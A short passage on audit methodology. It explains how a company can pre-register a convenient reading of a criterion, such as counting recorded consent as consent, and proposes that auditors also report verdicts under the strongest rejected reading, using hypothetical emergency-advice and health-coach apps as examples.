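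A company that fixes its reading early can still choose one it already expects to satisfy. The insurer knew from its logs that 98% of users had tapped "I agree", so it could have registered recorded consent as its reading months ahead and passed. The auditor can make this less rewarding by also reporting the verdict under the strongest reading the company rejected. For the emergency advice app, this needs no new data, because the same 3% error rate passes at a limit of 5% and fails at 2%. For the health coach, it would require an experiment with 2,000 users, and the insurer and the auditor would have to agree beforehand on who pays for it.
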